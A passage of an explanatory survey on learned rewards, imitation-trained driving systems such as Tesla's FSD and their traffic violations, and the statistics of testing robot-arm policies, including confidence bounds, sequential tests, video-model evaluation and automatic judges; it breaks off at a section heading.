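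The contractors gave higher rewards for being closer to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stay there, like the idle player in Beam Rider. Rahtz and colleagues anticipated this and programmed a bonus for eating. They also point out that ReQueST depends on people recognising danger on sight, and works best when danger has visible warning signs. It is less suited to a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where there is almost no visible warning before the cup breaks.

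Adding comparisons that involve a policy's latest behaviour may not be enough by itself. Tien and colleagues did this fifty times, each time using ten new rollouts from the current policy and retraining. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed badly.

### Better questions and better answers

More recent methods aim to get more information from each question. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six grid tasks with misleading cues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Successful runs end with the agent still and the water calm, so the learned reward may favour calm water anywhere. The paper's method picks the most informative rollout and asks the user to place it in a ranking of earlier ones. On a task with lava, this raised the average return from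 8.7 to 17.7, but the statistical evidence is modest because each method had only five runs.

Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, consider a robot that has seen a person choose a large red box over a small blue one every time. These choices could reflect a preference for red or for large boxes. Their method splits the learner's representation of each rollout into a part that matches the person's stated reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the reward to explain the choice using the matching part. When the researchers swapped the colours or changed the conditions in other ways, the reward was up to 1.5 times as accurate as those learned by competing methods.

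Reasons should help with the spinning arm, since nobody would give speed as a reason, but they might not help with feeding. "The spoon is closer to the mouth" names the right feature, but a network could still represent closeness as the signed distance, because the two agree in every demonstration.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot choose what to ask about. If demonstrators carry a coffee cup past a laptop at widely varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot looks for features that vary this much, states in words what it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that take those features into account. In simulation and with a real robot arm, this recovered people's rewards better than random questions did. But the feeding fault arose because the demonstrations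 were too alike, with every spoon coming from the front. The robot could take this low variation as a sign that the demonstrators had already made their wishes clear.

People can also change the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns from edits to the robot's surroundings as well as corrections to its movements. The method learned features that an earlier one, which used only movement corrections, could not. However, some versions applied those features too widely, and the researchers have not yet studied how people would use the method. For the feeding robot, a simple edit would be to turn the person's chair around. If the robot measures the distance d along a fixed direction in the room, approaches from the front would then have a positive d, and only a reward that peaks at the mouth would fit the demonstrations from both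 before and after the turn.

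## Cars trained on recorded human driving

The feeding robot failed because of its learned reward, but many driving systems have no learned reward to inspect because engineers train them to copy human driving directly. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu et al., 2022) describes imitation as one of the earliest and most popular ways to learn a driving policy. A car trained this way can pick up whatever its demonstrators usually do, including illegal habits. Even with perfect demonstrators, it can rely on a misleading cue or drift into situations that none of them encountered.

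### Rolling stops, programmed and learned

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. Two generations of the software have rolled through stop signs, apparently for different reasons.

In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars that could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes this as a designed function, released in October 2020. It worked only if the FSD profile settings enabled it, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. The rolling stop was therefore a setting, and Tesla fixed the problem by disabling it. Close following was also a setting at the time. The "Assertive" mode kept a shorter gap to the car ahead, according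 to the motoring website CarExpert.

Version 12 of Tesla's FSD software replaced most of the hand-written driving code with "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips", a description quoted by Chen in *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated it in August 2023. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, quotes Musk as saying that the software had no line of code for stopping at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed, rolled over the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that in Tesla's data, only 0.5 per cent of people stop completely. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted.

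This is the clearest public evidence of a learned traffic violation, although it rests on one drive and the company's own explanation. If people roll through 199 stop signs in 200, a network that copies them accurately will do the same. Engineers can't switch off this habit as they could the 2022 function. One remedy is to give full stops more weight in training. For full stops to make up 95 per cent of the weighted examples, each clip of a full stop would have to count about 3,800 times as much as a clip of a rolling stop. Any other habits of those few drivers would get the same extra weight.

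Another remedy is to choose the demonstrators. Tesla reports in *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, that trained operators drove about 2 million miles in Europe to supply high-quality examples. Tesla also tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities. FSD failed 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 7 per cent, and 846 of 34,024 traffic-light tests, or 2.5 per cent. A failure means the safety driver took over to keep the car safe or legal, and Tesla classed none of these failures as safety-critical. The stop-sign failures could include missed signs and other errors as well as rolling stops, so the 7 per cent doesn't measure how often FSD still rolls through stop signs as human drivers do. Many of the tests also repeat the same few junctions.

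When the car speeds, it is harder to tell whether the behaviour was learned or programmed. Tesla says its network imitates good human driving, but the company also designed the car to raise its maximum speed above the detected limit when traffic is faster, and asked European regulators to allow this. Tesla studied 680 recorded moments when the car was already above the detected limit, and in 98 per cent of them it was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. Because Tesla selected only these moments, we can't tell from this study how often the car speeds.

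### What the US inquiries have found

A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) lists problems with late yellow lights, stops at stop signs, changes of speed limit, and driving straight on from turn-only lanes. It marks the cause as "NR" (not reported). The speed problem depended partly on an offset that the driver could set. These cars ran software older than version 12, so the end-to-end network cannot explain their behaviour.

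In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a broader investigation covering about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured. Most of the reports concern cars that drove through red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. Few people routinely do either, and some of the cars stopped completely at a red light, then set off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. The cars may have had trouble reading the signals there rather than copied a habit from people, but the document gives no cause.

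In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which cites 62 complaints and asks, for each crash, how the software classified the traffic signals and what it planned to do. The answers could distinguish a car that misread a red light from one that read it correctly and drove through anyway. The second failure would more likely be a habit copied from human drivers.

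The cause is also unclear in two cases from 2026. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was engaged when a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed an 82-year-old man. This doesn't establish that the software had learned from people to ignore stop signs. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate further. None of NHTSA's documents mentions close following.

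To show that the software learned a violation from human drivers, an investigator would ideally compare how often the software commits it with how often the training drivers did, then retrain the software without examples of the violation and see whether it still occurs. Only the developer has the data to do this.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A car trained to imitate human drivers can also learn to take a correct action in response to the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical camera that films both the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on the recordings can learn to brake when it sees the light, although the light is an effect of braking.

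Suppose a recording has ten frames a second and the driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. In each frame, the brake light shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on makes only two mistakes in each minute's 600 frames, one when braking starts and one when it ends, so it predicts 99.7 per cent of the driver's actions. On the road it never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

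Covering the dashboard is not enough to solve this, because other inputs carry the same information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that see past observations and learn to repeat their previous action. In the related inertia problem, a policy that sees the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. This is nearly always true from one frame to the next in the recordings, but a car that follows the rule may never pull away.

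De Haan and colleagues reproduce a comparison from an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two networks of the same design learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent path.

| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
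| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with the path predicted human driving better but drove about half as far and collided almost twice as often. The collision counts varied widely (by ±5.72 and ±2.55), so they are weak evidence alone, but this network did worse on all three driving measures. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in Pong. When they printed the previous action on the screen, the policy's prediction error on held-out play fell, but so did its score.

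Held-out recordings can't reveal this fault because a person is still driving in them, so the light and the braking are related in the usual way. That relationship changes only when the policy takes control.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it can drive with any subset. They then let it drive with different subsets to see which work. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, but the method needs only a limited number of drives because it estimates a single weight for each input. It also needs either a task score for each drive or a person who can say what they would have done.

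Other remedies use different information. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state to find and hide misleading inputs. Under the paper's assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the demonstrator, but the paper tests it only on two simple control tasks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked, which could help if drivers look at the pedestrian and not at the brake light. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another form. The general alternative is to keep asking the demonstrator for help, which is expensive.

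### When small errors lead somewhere new

A car that responds to the right cues will still make small errors. If it drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its cameras capture a view that seldom appears in recordings of careful drivers, so its next action is less reliable and may take it further off course.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Suppose a drive has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, measured in situations the demonstrator met. Then

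expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 300 (half a minute at ten decisions a second), the extra cost is at most 300² × 0.001 = 90. If each error added 1 to the cost and the car recovered at once, the extra cost would be 300 × 0.001 = 0.3.

The limit of 90 is reached when all the errors come at the start. A policy can average one error in a thousand steps by making an error on the first step 30 per cent of the time and none afterwards. If the car never recovers, it incurs a penalty of 1 on each of the 300 steps, so the expected total is 0.3 × 300 = 90. If the errors are spread evenly and the car still never recovers, the expected total is about 41.

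Drivers can usually recover from a small drift, and Ross and colleagues prove a lower limit for such cases:

extra cost ≤ uTε

u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. With u = 10, the limit is 3. But ε now has to be the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and recordings of good driving contain few of these.

DAgger, an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, collects the missing examples. The current policy drives, and the demonstrator records what they would have done in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the training data, trains a new policy, and repeats the process. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. De Haan and colleagues point out that on a real road, it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained policy gets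 into.

In later work, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that errors need not grow quadratically with the number of steps, T, if engineers train the policy to maximise the log-probability of the recorded actions. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the limit on error grows only in proportion to T, and it doesn't grow at all if the total reward has a fixed range. These results require a single network, used at every step, that can represent the demonstrator exactly. The network couldn't do this if the driver could see past a parked van but the cameras couldn't.

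*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) reaches a much worse result for continuous actions such as steering angles. The error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with T, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. This holds for any method that learns only from demonstrations, including IRL. Foster and colleagues' more favorable result assumes that the policy matches the demonstrator's action exactly most of the time, which is possible with the buttons of a game but unrealistic for a steering angle. However, when Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, errors did not grow with the length of the task, so exponential growth is a worst case that does not always occur.

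Simchowitz and colleagues also show that cloning can work well if the demonstrations are spread widely enough, which for a car would mean recording people as they recover from drifts. Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses both approaches. Chunking has a drawback on a road, since a car that commits to eight actions at ten a second can't respond to a pedestrian for 0.8 seconds.

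### Four ways to test a driving policy

Engineers have four common ways to check a driving policy, and each gives the policy a different degree of control over what happens next.

| Test | Who controls the car | What other road users do | Example of a fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded drives | The recorded driver | Repeat the recording | Braking only when the brake light is on |
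| Log replay | The policy | Repeat the recording | Merging into a gap that opened for someone else |
| Simulation with reactive traffic | The policy | Respond as a model predicts | Cutting in on drivers who always give way |
| Supervised road miles | The policy, with a person ready to take over | Respond as people do | Crashes that the supervisor prevents |

The first test is open-loop because the policy's predictions don't affect its inputs. It is easy to run and repeat, and it shows whether the policy has learned to predict what human drivers do. However, a policy can score better on this test and still drive worse, as the Grand Theft Auto comparison shows.

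Log replay puts the policy in control of its own car, so it would immediately expose a car that never brakes. But the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the policy does. If a recorded driver slowed to let the human merge, that driver also slows in the replay, even if the tested car merges aggressively, which makes the policy look safer than it is. Replay can also make the policy look less safe than it is. If the policy brakes earlier than the human did, a recorded car may hit it from behind when a real driver would have slowed down.

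Reactive traffic removes these errors but requires a model of how people respond. Some simulators use a formula for how drivers follow the car in front, and others use driver models learned from data. If the simulated drivers always brake in time, a policy that cuts in sharply will never crash. Simulated drivers cloned from recordings can have the same faults as the car under test.

Testing on real roads does not require a model of how other people behave, but when a human supervises the driving, the results reflect both the software and the supervisor. For North America in 2025, Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day, all of which may affect when drivers switch FSD on.

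In Europe, Tesla's engineering fleet drove FSD for nearly a million miles with no collisions that the company attributes to the software. At the collision rates Tesla reports for its European customers driving manually, the same mix of roads would have produced about one, so a record of none is unsurprising. (The next section deals with how many trials such claims need.)

A closed-loop test also finds only the faults that its designers chose to score. If the score counts only collisions, a car will not be penalized for rolling through stop signs at empty junctions.

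### Adding a penalty for crashes

Lu and colleagues, mostly at the driverless-car company Waymo, combined imitation with reinforcement learning to reduce crashes in rare situations. Their policy maximises

expected return + λ × average log-probability of the human's actions

where λ sets how strongly the policy imitates people. The reward is simple. It is zero when the nearest vehicle is at least a metre away and falls as the gap shrinks below that, and a similar penalty applies within a metre of the road's edge. In familiar situations, the recordings guide the policy. In situations the recordings barely cover, the reward has more influence.

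The training data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier estimated which segments were most likely to end in a collision or near miss. On the hardest segments, combining imitation with reinforcement learning led to 38 per cent fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than imitation alone and 40 per cent fewer than reinforcement learning alone. When trained only on the hardest 1 per cent of segments, imitation alone did significantly worse, while the combined method still performed well.

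Lu and colleagues say they were the first to combine imitation and reinforcement learning on so much real driving data. The tests replayed recorded drives, so other road users could not react to the policy's car. The researchers limited the resulting errors by keeping the segments short and using imitation to keep the policy close to the recorded drive.

The reward has a term for crashes but none for traffic law. It does not penalise a car for driving two metres behind another at motorway speed or for rolling through an empty junction. If the recorded drivers did these things, the imitation term encourages them.

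An engineer could add a penalty for rolling through stop signs, but it would have to outweigh the imitation term. If the policy makes a single choice between stopping and rolling, and 0.5 per cent of the recorded drivers stop, the penalty has to be about 20 times λ for the policy to stop 95 per cent of the time. For it to stop 99.9 per cent of the time, the penalty has to be about 995 times λ, because the log-probability in the imitation term falls steeply as the policy comes close to ruling out what most drivers did. Removing the rolling stops from the recordings would avoid this conflict.

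The choice of penalty also matters for tailgating. *Drive My Way*, the personalised driving system, limits time to collision, which is the gap between two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. If one car follows five metres behind another at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, so the limit would miss the tailgating. A two-second minimum gap would catch it.

Explicit rules can also override the network. Lu and colleagues mention a rule-based fallback layer as a possible addition to their method. Such a layer could stop the car at every stop sign, whatever the network's output. Engineers can test a rule like this condition by condition, which they can't do with a network's habits. The rule would still fail if the car failed to detect the sign, and engineers could write a rule that is itself unlawful, as Tesla's 2022 function shows.

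### The case for driving like a person

Removing every human habit could create other dangers. Lu and colleagues argue that a policy trained only by reinforcement learning may be technically safe but unnatural, and may struggle to make progress where drivers have to coordinate. In their tests, such a policy swerved more and accelerated abruptly. Other people predict what a car will do from their experience of human drivers, so they may find unusual driving hard to anticipate. Tesla similarly argues that matching the speed of traffic prevents a car that has misread the limit from driving much more slowly than everyone around it.

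Other road users' expectations are a good reason to copy how people brake for a queue, position themselves in a lane or take turns at a roundabout, but a weaker reason to copy their violations. A pedestrian about to cross may expect a car to stop at a stop sign even if the driver behind it expects it to roll through.

Waymo's experiment can't measure how much predictability matters, because the other road users were replayed from recordings and didn't have to predict what the car would do. A more direct test would put people in a shared driving simulator and compare how many near misses they have around a car that stops fully and around one that rolls through stops.

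## Robot arms trained by teleoperation: how many trials are enough

Cloned policies also control robot arms, and real trials are easier to repeat with an arm than on a road. In teleoperation, a person steers the arm remotely while a computer records the camera images and movements. Engineers then clone a policy from the recordings, and usually test it by running it and counting successes. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of robot arms often stop at 10 to 60 trials.

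### What fifty successes prove

Suppose an arm puts a cup on a shelf 50 times without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Fifty trials are therefore enough to rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent, which would produce this result only 0.5 per cent of the time, but not a rate of 2 per cent, which would produce it 36 per cent of the time.

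By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would give a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot arm completes 50 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 5.8 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives 3/n as an approximation of this limit, where n is the number of trials. To claim a failure rate below 1 per cent with the same confidence, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

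| Trials | Highest failure rate left if none fail | Highest failure rate left if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The last column uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which sets the upper bound at the failure rate that would produce one failure or none only 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence means that testers who apply the method to many robots will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. To calculate the probability that this particular arm fails less than 5.8 per cent of the time, they would also need a prior, as in Bayesian IRL.

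Comparing two policies can take even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that it takes about 356 trials of each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a 60 per cent success rate and a 70 per cent one.

### A bin with its weight in the wrong place

These numbers hold only if each trial is an independent sample of the conditions the robot will meet in use. *Physical AI* warns that trials may share a set-up or an operator. Suppose the 50 trials were run ten a day over five days, and success depends entirely on the day's lighting. The test then contains only five independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

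*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a distribution of environments, which can vary in objects, lighting, table texture and starting positions. Its confidence intervals apply only to that distribution.

A small change outside the tested conditions can make a policy fail. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, describes a robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Demonstrators slid the bin into place in two thirds of their runs, and in the rest they picked it up and repositioned it first. The cloned policy always slid it. When Agia changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the robot could not see, the policy failed every time, and no number of trials with the original bin would have revealed this.

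Moving to a different simulator can also make a policy fail. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) fine-tuned NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. The fine-tuned model succeeded in 97.65 per cent of trials in one simulator and in none of 68 trials in another. Kim attributes the gap to differences in graphics, physics, objects and cameras. But the six other models Kim tried also scored zero, even with ordinary lighting and objects, so the failures may be partly due to how the second test connected the models to the robot.

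### Succeeding in an unsafe way

The success rate also depends on what the tester counts as success. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that five of the 200 scenes in a simulated benchmark register as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy has done anything meaningful, so a robot that never moved would score 2.5 per cent. The researchers excluded those scenes and watched a recording of every other success they reported.

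A common check in simulators covers only the final state, so a trial counts as a success if the cup ends up on the shelf, even if the arm swept past someone's face on the way. The person steering the arm may have moved it that way in an empty room, and a cloned policy can repeat the movement in an occupied one. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. It reports that across benchmarks that measure safety separately from task success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

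Testers can count each kind of harm separately. Suppose the arm placed the cup in all 50 trials but touched a bystander in three of them. Its task failure rate is then at most 5.8 per cent, but it could touch someone in up to 14.8 per cent of runs. SafeManip, one of the systems in the survey, checks whole simulated runs against rules about what must happen and when. It reads object positions directly from the simulator, so a real robot would need cameras or other sensors accurate enough to supply them.

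### Stopping early without spoiling the error rate

Real trials are slow, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they decide when to stop by looking at the results, the usual error rates no longer hold.

Suppose a tester plans 299 trials to show that an arm fails less than 1 per cent of the time, and the arm fails once. A test fixed in advance at 473 trials would have allowed one failure, so the tester continues to 473. An arm that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time has a 5.0 per cent chance of passing at 299 trials and a further 2.6 per cent chance of passing at 473, for a total of 7.6 per cent. Extending the test again after a second failure would raise that total further.

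Snyder and colleagues solve this problem for comparisons between two policies. Their method, N-SCORE, works like a gambler who bets that the new policy is better than the old one. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. In each round both policies attempt the task, each gets a score from 0 to 1, and the money changes as follows:

new amount = old amount × (1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

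The number ξ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money staked in each round. The method can adjust ξ between rounds, using only earlier results. Testing stops in favour of the new policy when the money reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable error rate. For an error rate of 5 per cent, 1/α is 20.

With ξ = 0.5, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the money by 1.5, and a round in which only the old one succeeds halves it. Eight wins in a row turn 1 into 25.6, which is above the threshold of 20, so the test can stop. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the expected amount never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the gambler then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This limit applies to the whole sequence of rounds, so the tester can check after every round and stop at any time.

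Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to results from an earlier study, which compared a policy pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one task each. The fixed plan for five simulated tasks was 200 trials per policy on each task, or 2,000 in total. N-SCORE needed 598, which is 70 per cent fewer. On five tasks with real arms, it needed 286 trials instead of 500, or 43 per cent fewer. Two of the ten comparisons were still undecided after all their trials.

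Much of the saving came from giving partial credit for completing part of a task. When each trial counted only as a success or a failure, the best sequential method needed 1,280 simulated trials. That scoring doesn't distinguish an arm that nearly finished from one that never moved. With partial credit, an older betting method needed 604 trials in simulation and 260 on real arms, about as many as N-SCORE needed on these tasks. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage in a comparison of four policies on real robots, where it needed 1,419 trials and the older method needed 1,881.

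The 5 per cent is the chance of declaring a new policy better when it isn't. The theorem as printed instead gives a limit on the chance that a declared improvement is false. Suppose a team tests 100 changes, of which five are real improvements, and detects all five. About 4.75 of the other 95 could also pass, so nearly half of the declared improvements would be false.

N-SCORE shows which policy is better on average, but both could still be dangerous. A tester could use the same kind of bet to certify a failure rate below 1 per cent. Each success would multiply the money by 1/0.99, and a failure would lose all of it. Reaching 20 then takes 299 successes, the same number as before. No valid test can do it in fewer, because an arm that fails 1 per cent of the time completes 298 clean trials slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. If a failure loses only half the money, the tester can continue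 after one, but needs 595 successes and about 138 more for each failure. Early stopping can save many trials when an arm is clearly bad, but it can't reduce the number needed to prove a low failure rate.

### Looking for conditions that cause failure

Testers can also choose conditions in which the arm is likely to fail. In a simulated pick-and-place task, Kim varied up to eight conditions, including friction, the object's weight and size, errors in the joints and the number of obstacles. A scripted controller ran 10,000 trials on each of two arms, spread evenly over these conditions. Kim then found the ranges in which one of the arms succeeded 30 to 70 per cent of the time, and ran 10,000 more trials within them.

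From the results for that arm, Kim fitted a formula for the friction at which it succeeds half the time with an object of m kilograms:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The formula gives a friction of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, but the fitted model predicts only 39 per cent success at that friction. Kim also recommends operating the arm only where friction is above 0.49, but success again averages 50 per cent at that point. Kim requires a 92 per cent success rate for release, which the model predicts for a 0.1 kg object only at a friction of about 1.1.

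The tester chooses difficult conditions in such a search, so the share of failures it finds should not be read as the failure rate in use. Of the additional trials, 36 per cent failed. If one job in fifty takes place under conditions like these, those jobs contribute about 0.7 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

The search may also miss the most serious dangers. If an arm succeeds 99 per cent of the time under some conditions and crushes someone's hand the other 1 per cent, those conditions fall outside the 30 to 70 per cent range and get no extra trials. A search for severe harm would have to score how close each run came to causing it, for example by recording the arm's distance from a person or the force it applied to them.

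### Who justifies the threshold?

A release gate is a set of conditions that a policy must meet before deployment. ROBOGATE has five, and a policy must meet all of them:

| Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | At least 92% |
| Average time per job | At most 1.1 times the baseline |
| Collisions | None |
| Dropped objects | At most 3% |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline rate |

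Kim writes that the thresholds come from industrial safety standards but doesn't show how, and notes that the standards offer limited guidance on learned policies. The derivation gives no reason for allowing a robot to drop 3 per cent of its objects, or for setting the same limit for foam blocks and bottles of acid.

The gate also doesn't account for chance. With no collisions in ROBOGATE's 68 test scenarios, the true collision rate could still be 4.3 per cent. A developer can also make a policy more likely to pass by running fewer trials. A policy that collides once in a thousand jobs has a 93 per cent chance of completing 68 trials without a collision, but only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without one.

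*CORE-RL* (2026) avoids this problem by certifying a policy only if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate is below the required threshold. More trials without failures lower the bound, so a developer with a good policy has a reason to keep testing. The rule also separates the confidence level, which limits the error due to chance, from the threshold, which reflects how much risk the people deploying the robot will accept.

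The people responsible for the deployment, and preferably those who will work beside the robot, have to decide how much harm is tolerable, because statistics can't determine that. The number of trials needed follows from their decision. Suppose an arm does 1,000 jobs a day and they would accept one harmful contact a year. The rate must then be no higher than one in 365,000 jobs, and showing this by trials alone would take about 1.1 million trials without a harmful contact.

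A claim this strong needs other support, such as motors too weak to injure anyone. Wan and colleagues describe a safety layer that allows an action only if the arm can stop completely before a person could get within its reach. Engineers can prove that such a layer works, provided they are right about how quickly the arm can stop and how fast people can move.

### Trials inside a video model

Another way to get more trials is to generate them with a learned video model, which takes a camera image and a sequence of robot actions and produces a video of what would happen next. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested one such model, HF-WM, as a way of evaluating policies.

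The test used six policies and the same 90 sessions for each, for a total of 540 evaluations. HF-WM received the first image and the action sequence from each session and generated the rest of the video. GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the task had succeeded. The predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and differed from them by 2.41 percentage points on average. The predicted ranking was correct except for a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one session.

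This is good evidence that HF-WM can rank these six policies, but six is a small sample. A standard calculation gives the correlation a 95 per cent interval of about 0.84 to 0.998.

The correlation provides almost no information about rare harm. If HF-WM had overestimated every policy's success rate by a further ten points, the correlation would be the same. The average error would reveal that, but it is 2.41 points, or about two sessions in 90, which is larger than the rate of a harm that occurs once in a hundred runs. Errors can also cancel out. If five failures look like successes and five successes look like failures, the predicted success rate is exactly right. GPT-5 judged only whether the task succeeded, so a run in which the arm swept past someone's face could still be scored as a success.

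HF-WM also received each action sequence in advance, so the policies could not react to the generated images. Replacing real trials would require a closed-loop test, in which policies respond to the video and its small errors could compound.

Video models have particular trouble with failures because their training videos mostly show successes. Tu and colleagues measured how far the movements in generated videos departed from the robot's actions. The error for OSCAR, the best earlier model on this measure, was 0.445 on successful runs and 0.712 on failed ones, compared with 0.328 and 0.336 for HF-WM. HF-WM's training used altered actions, such as opening the gripper while it held an object, and rewarded videos that followed the actions and looked physically plausible. In one video generated before this training, a cup stayed in the air after the gripper let go, so a tester relying on the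 video would think the robot had kept hold of the cup.

SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, can correct a simulator's average error with a few real trials. It pairs them with simulated trials and shifts the simulated estimate by the average difference. If 1,000 simulated trials give a success rate of 90 per cent, and the simulator overestimated the rate by 6 percentage points across 50 paired trials, the corrected estimate is 84 per cent. The correction is less useful for rare harm, because the 50 real trials may well include none.

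### Automatic judges

Hundreds of thousands of trials would also be too many for people to watch. Wan and colleagues compare human judges, fixed rules, trained models and signals from the policy itself, and find that judgements that are cheaper or available sooner are generally less trustworthy. In one study they cite, leading AI models made serious errors on tasks that people judged easily, and labelled a failed attempt to open a drawer a success. In another, a judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between recorded and generated videos, which the researchers attributed to flaws in the generated ones.

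An automatic judge's errors weaken any bound based on its verdicts. If it misses half of all failures, 299 trials with no detected failure show only that the arm fails less than 2 per cent of the time. To show that the judge misses fewer than 10 per cent of failures, an engineer must test it on at least 29 known failures, and it must detect all of them. Those failures must also resemble the ones that matter, since a judge that reliably detects dropped cups may miss a pinched finger.

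The same arithmetic applies to monitors that detect failures while a robot is working. Agia developed one that checks for erratic movement and lack of progress. It caught all ten failures in a test with a real robot, but a monitor that misses 26 per cent of failures would also catch all ten one time in twenty.

Training on a judge's scores reinforces behaviour that the judge wrongly rates highly, just as training on a learned reward does. To detect this, Wan and colleagues suggest using other judges, not used in training, to score the policy before and after it. If success rises from 60 to 90 per cent by the training judge's scores but only from 60 to 70 by the others', the other scores confirm only a third of the improvement. Testers could also search for behaviour that a judge wrongly accepts, but according to the survey, nobody in robotics had yet done this with a learned judge.

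### Tracing a failure to its demonstrations

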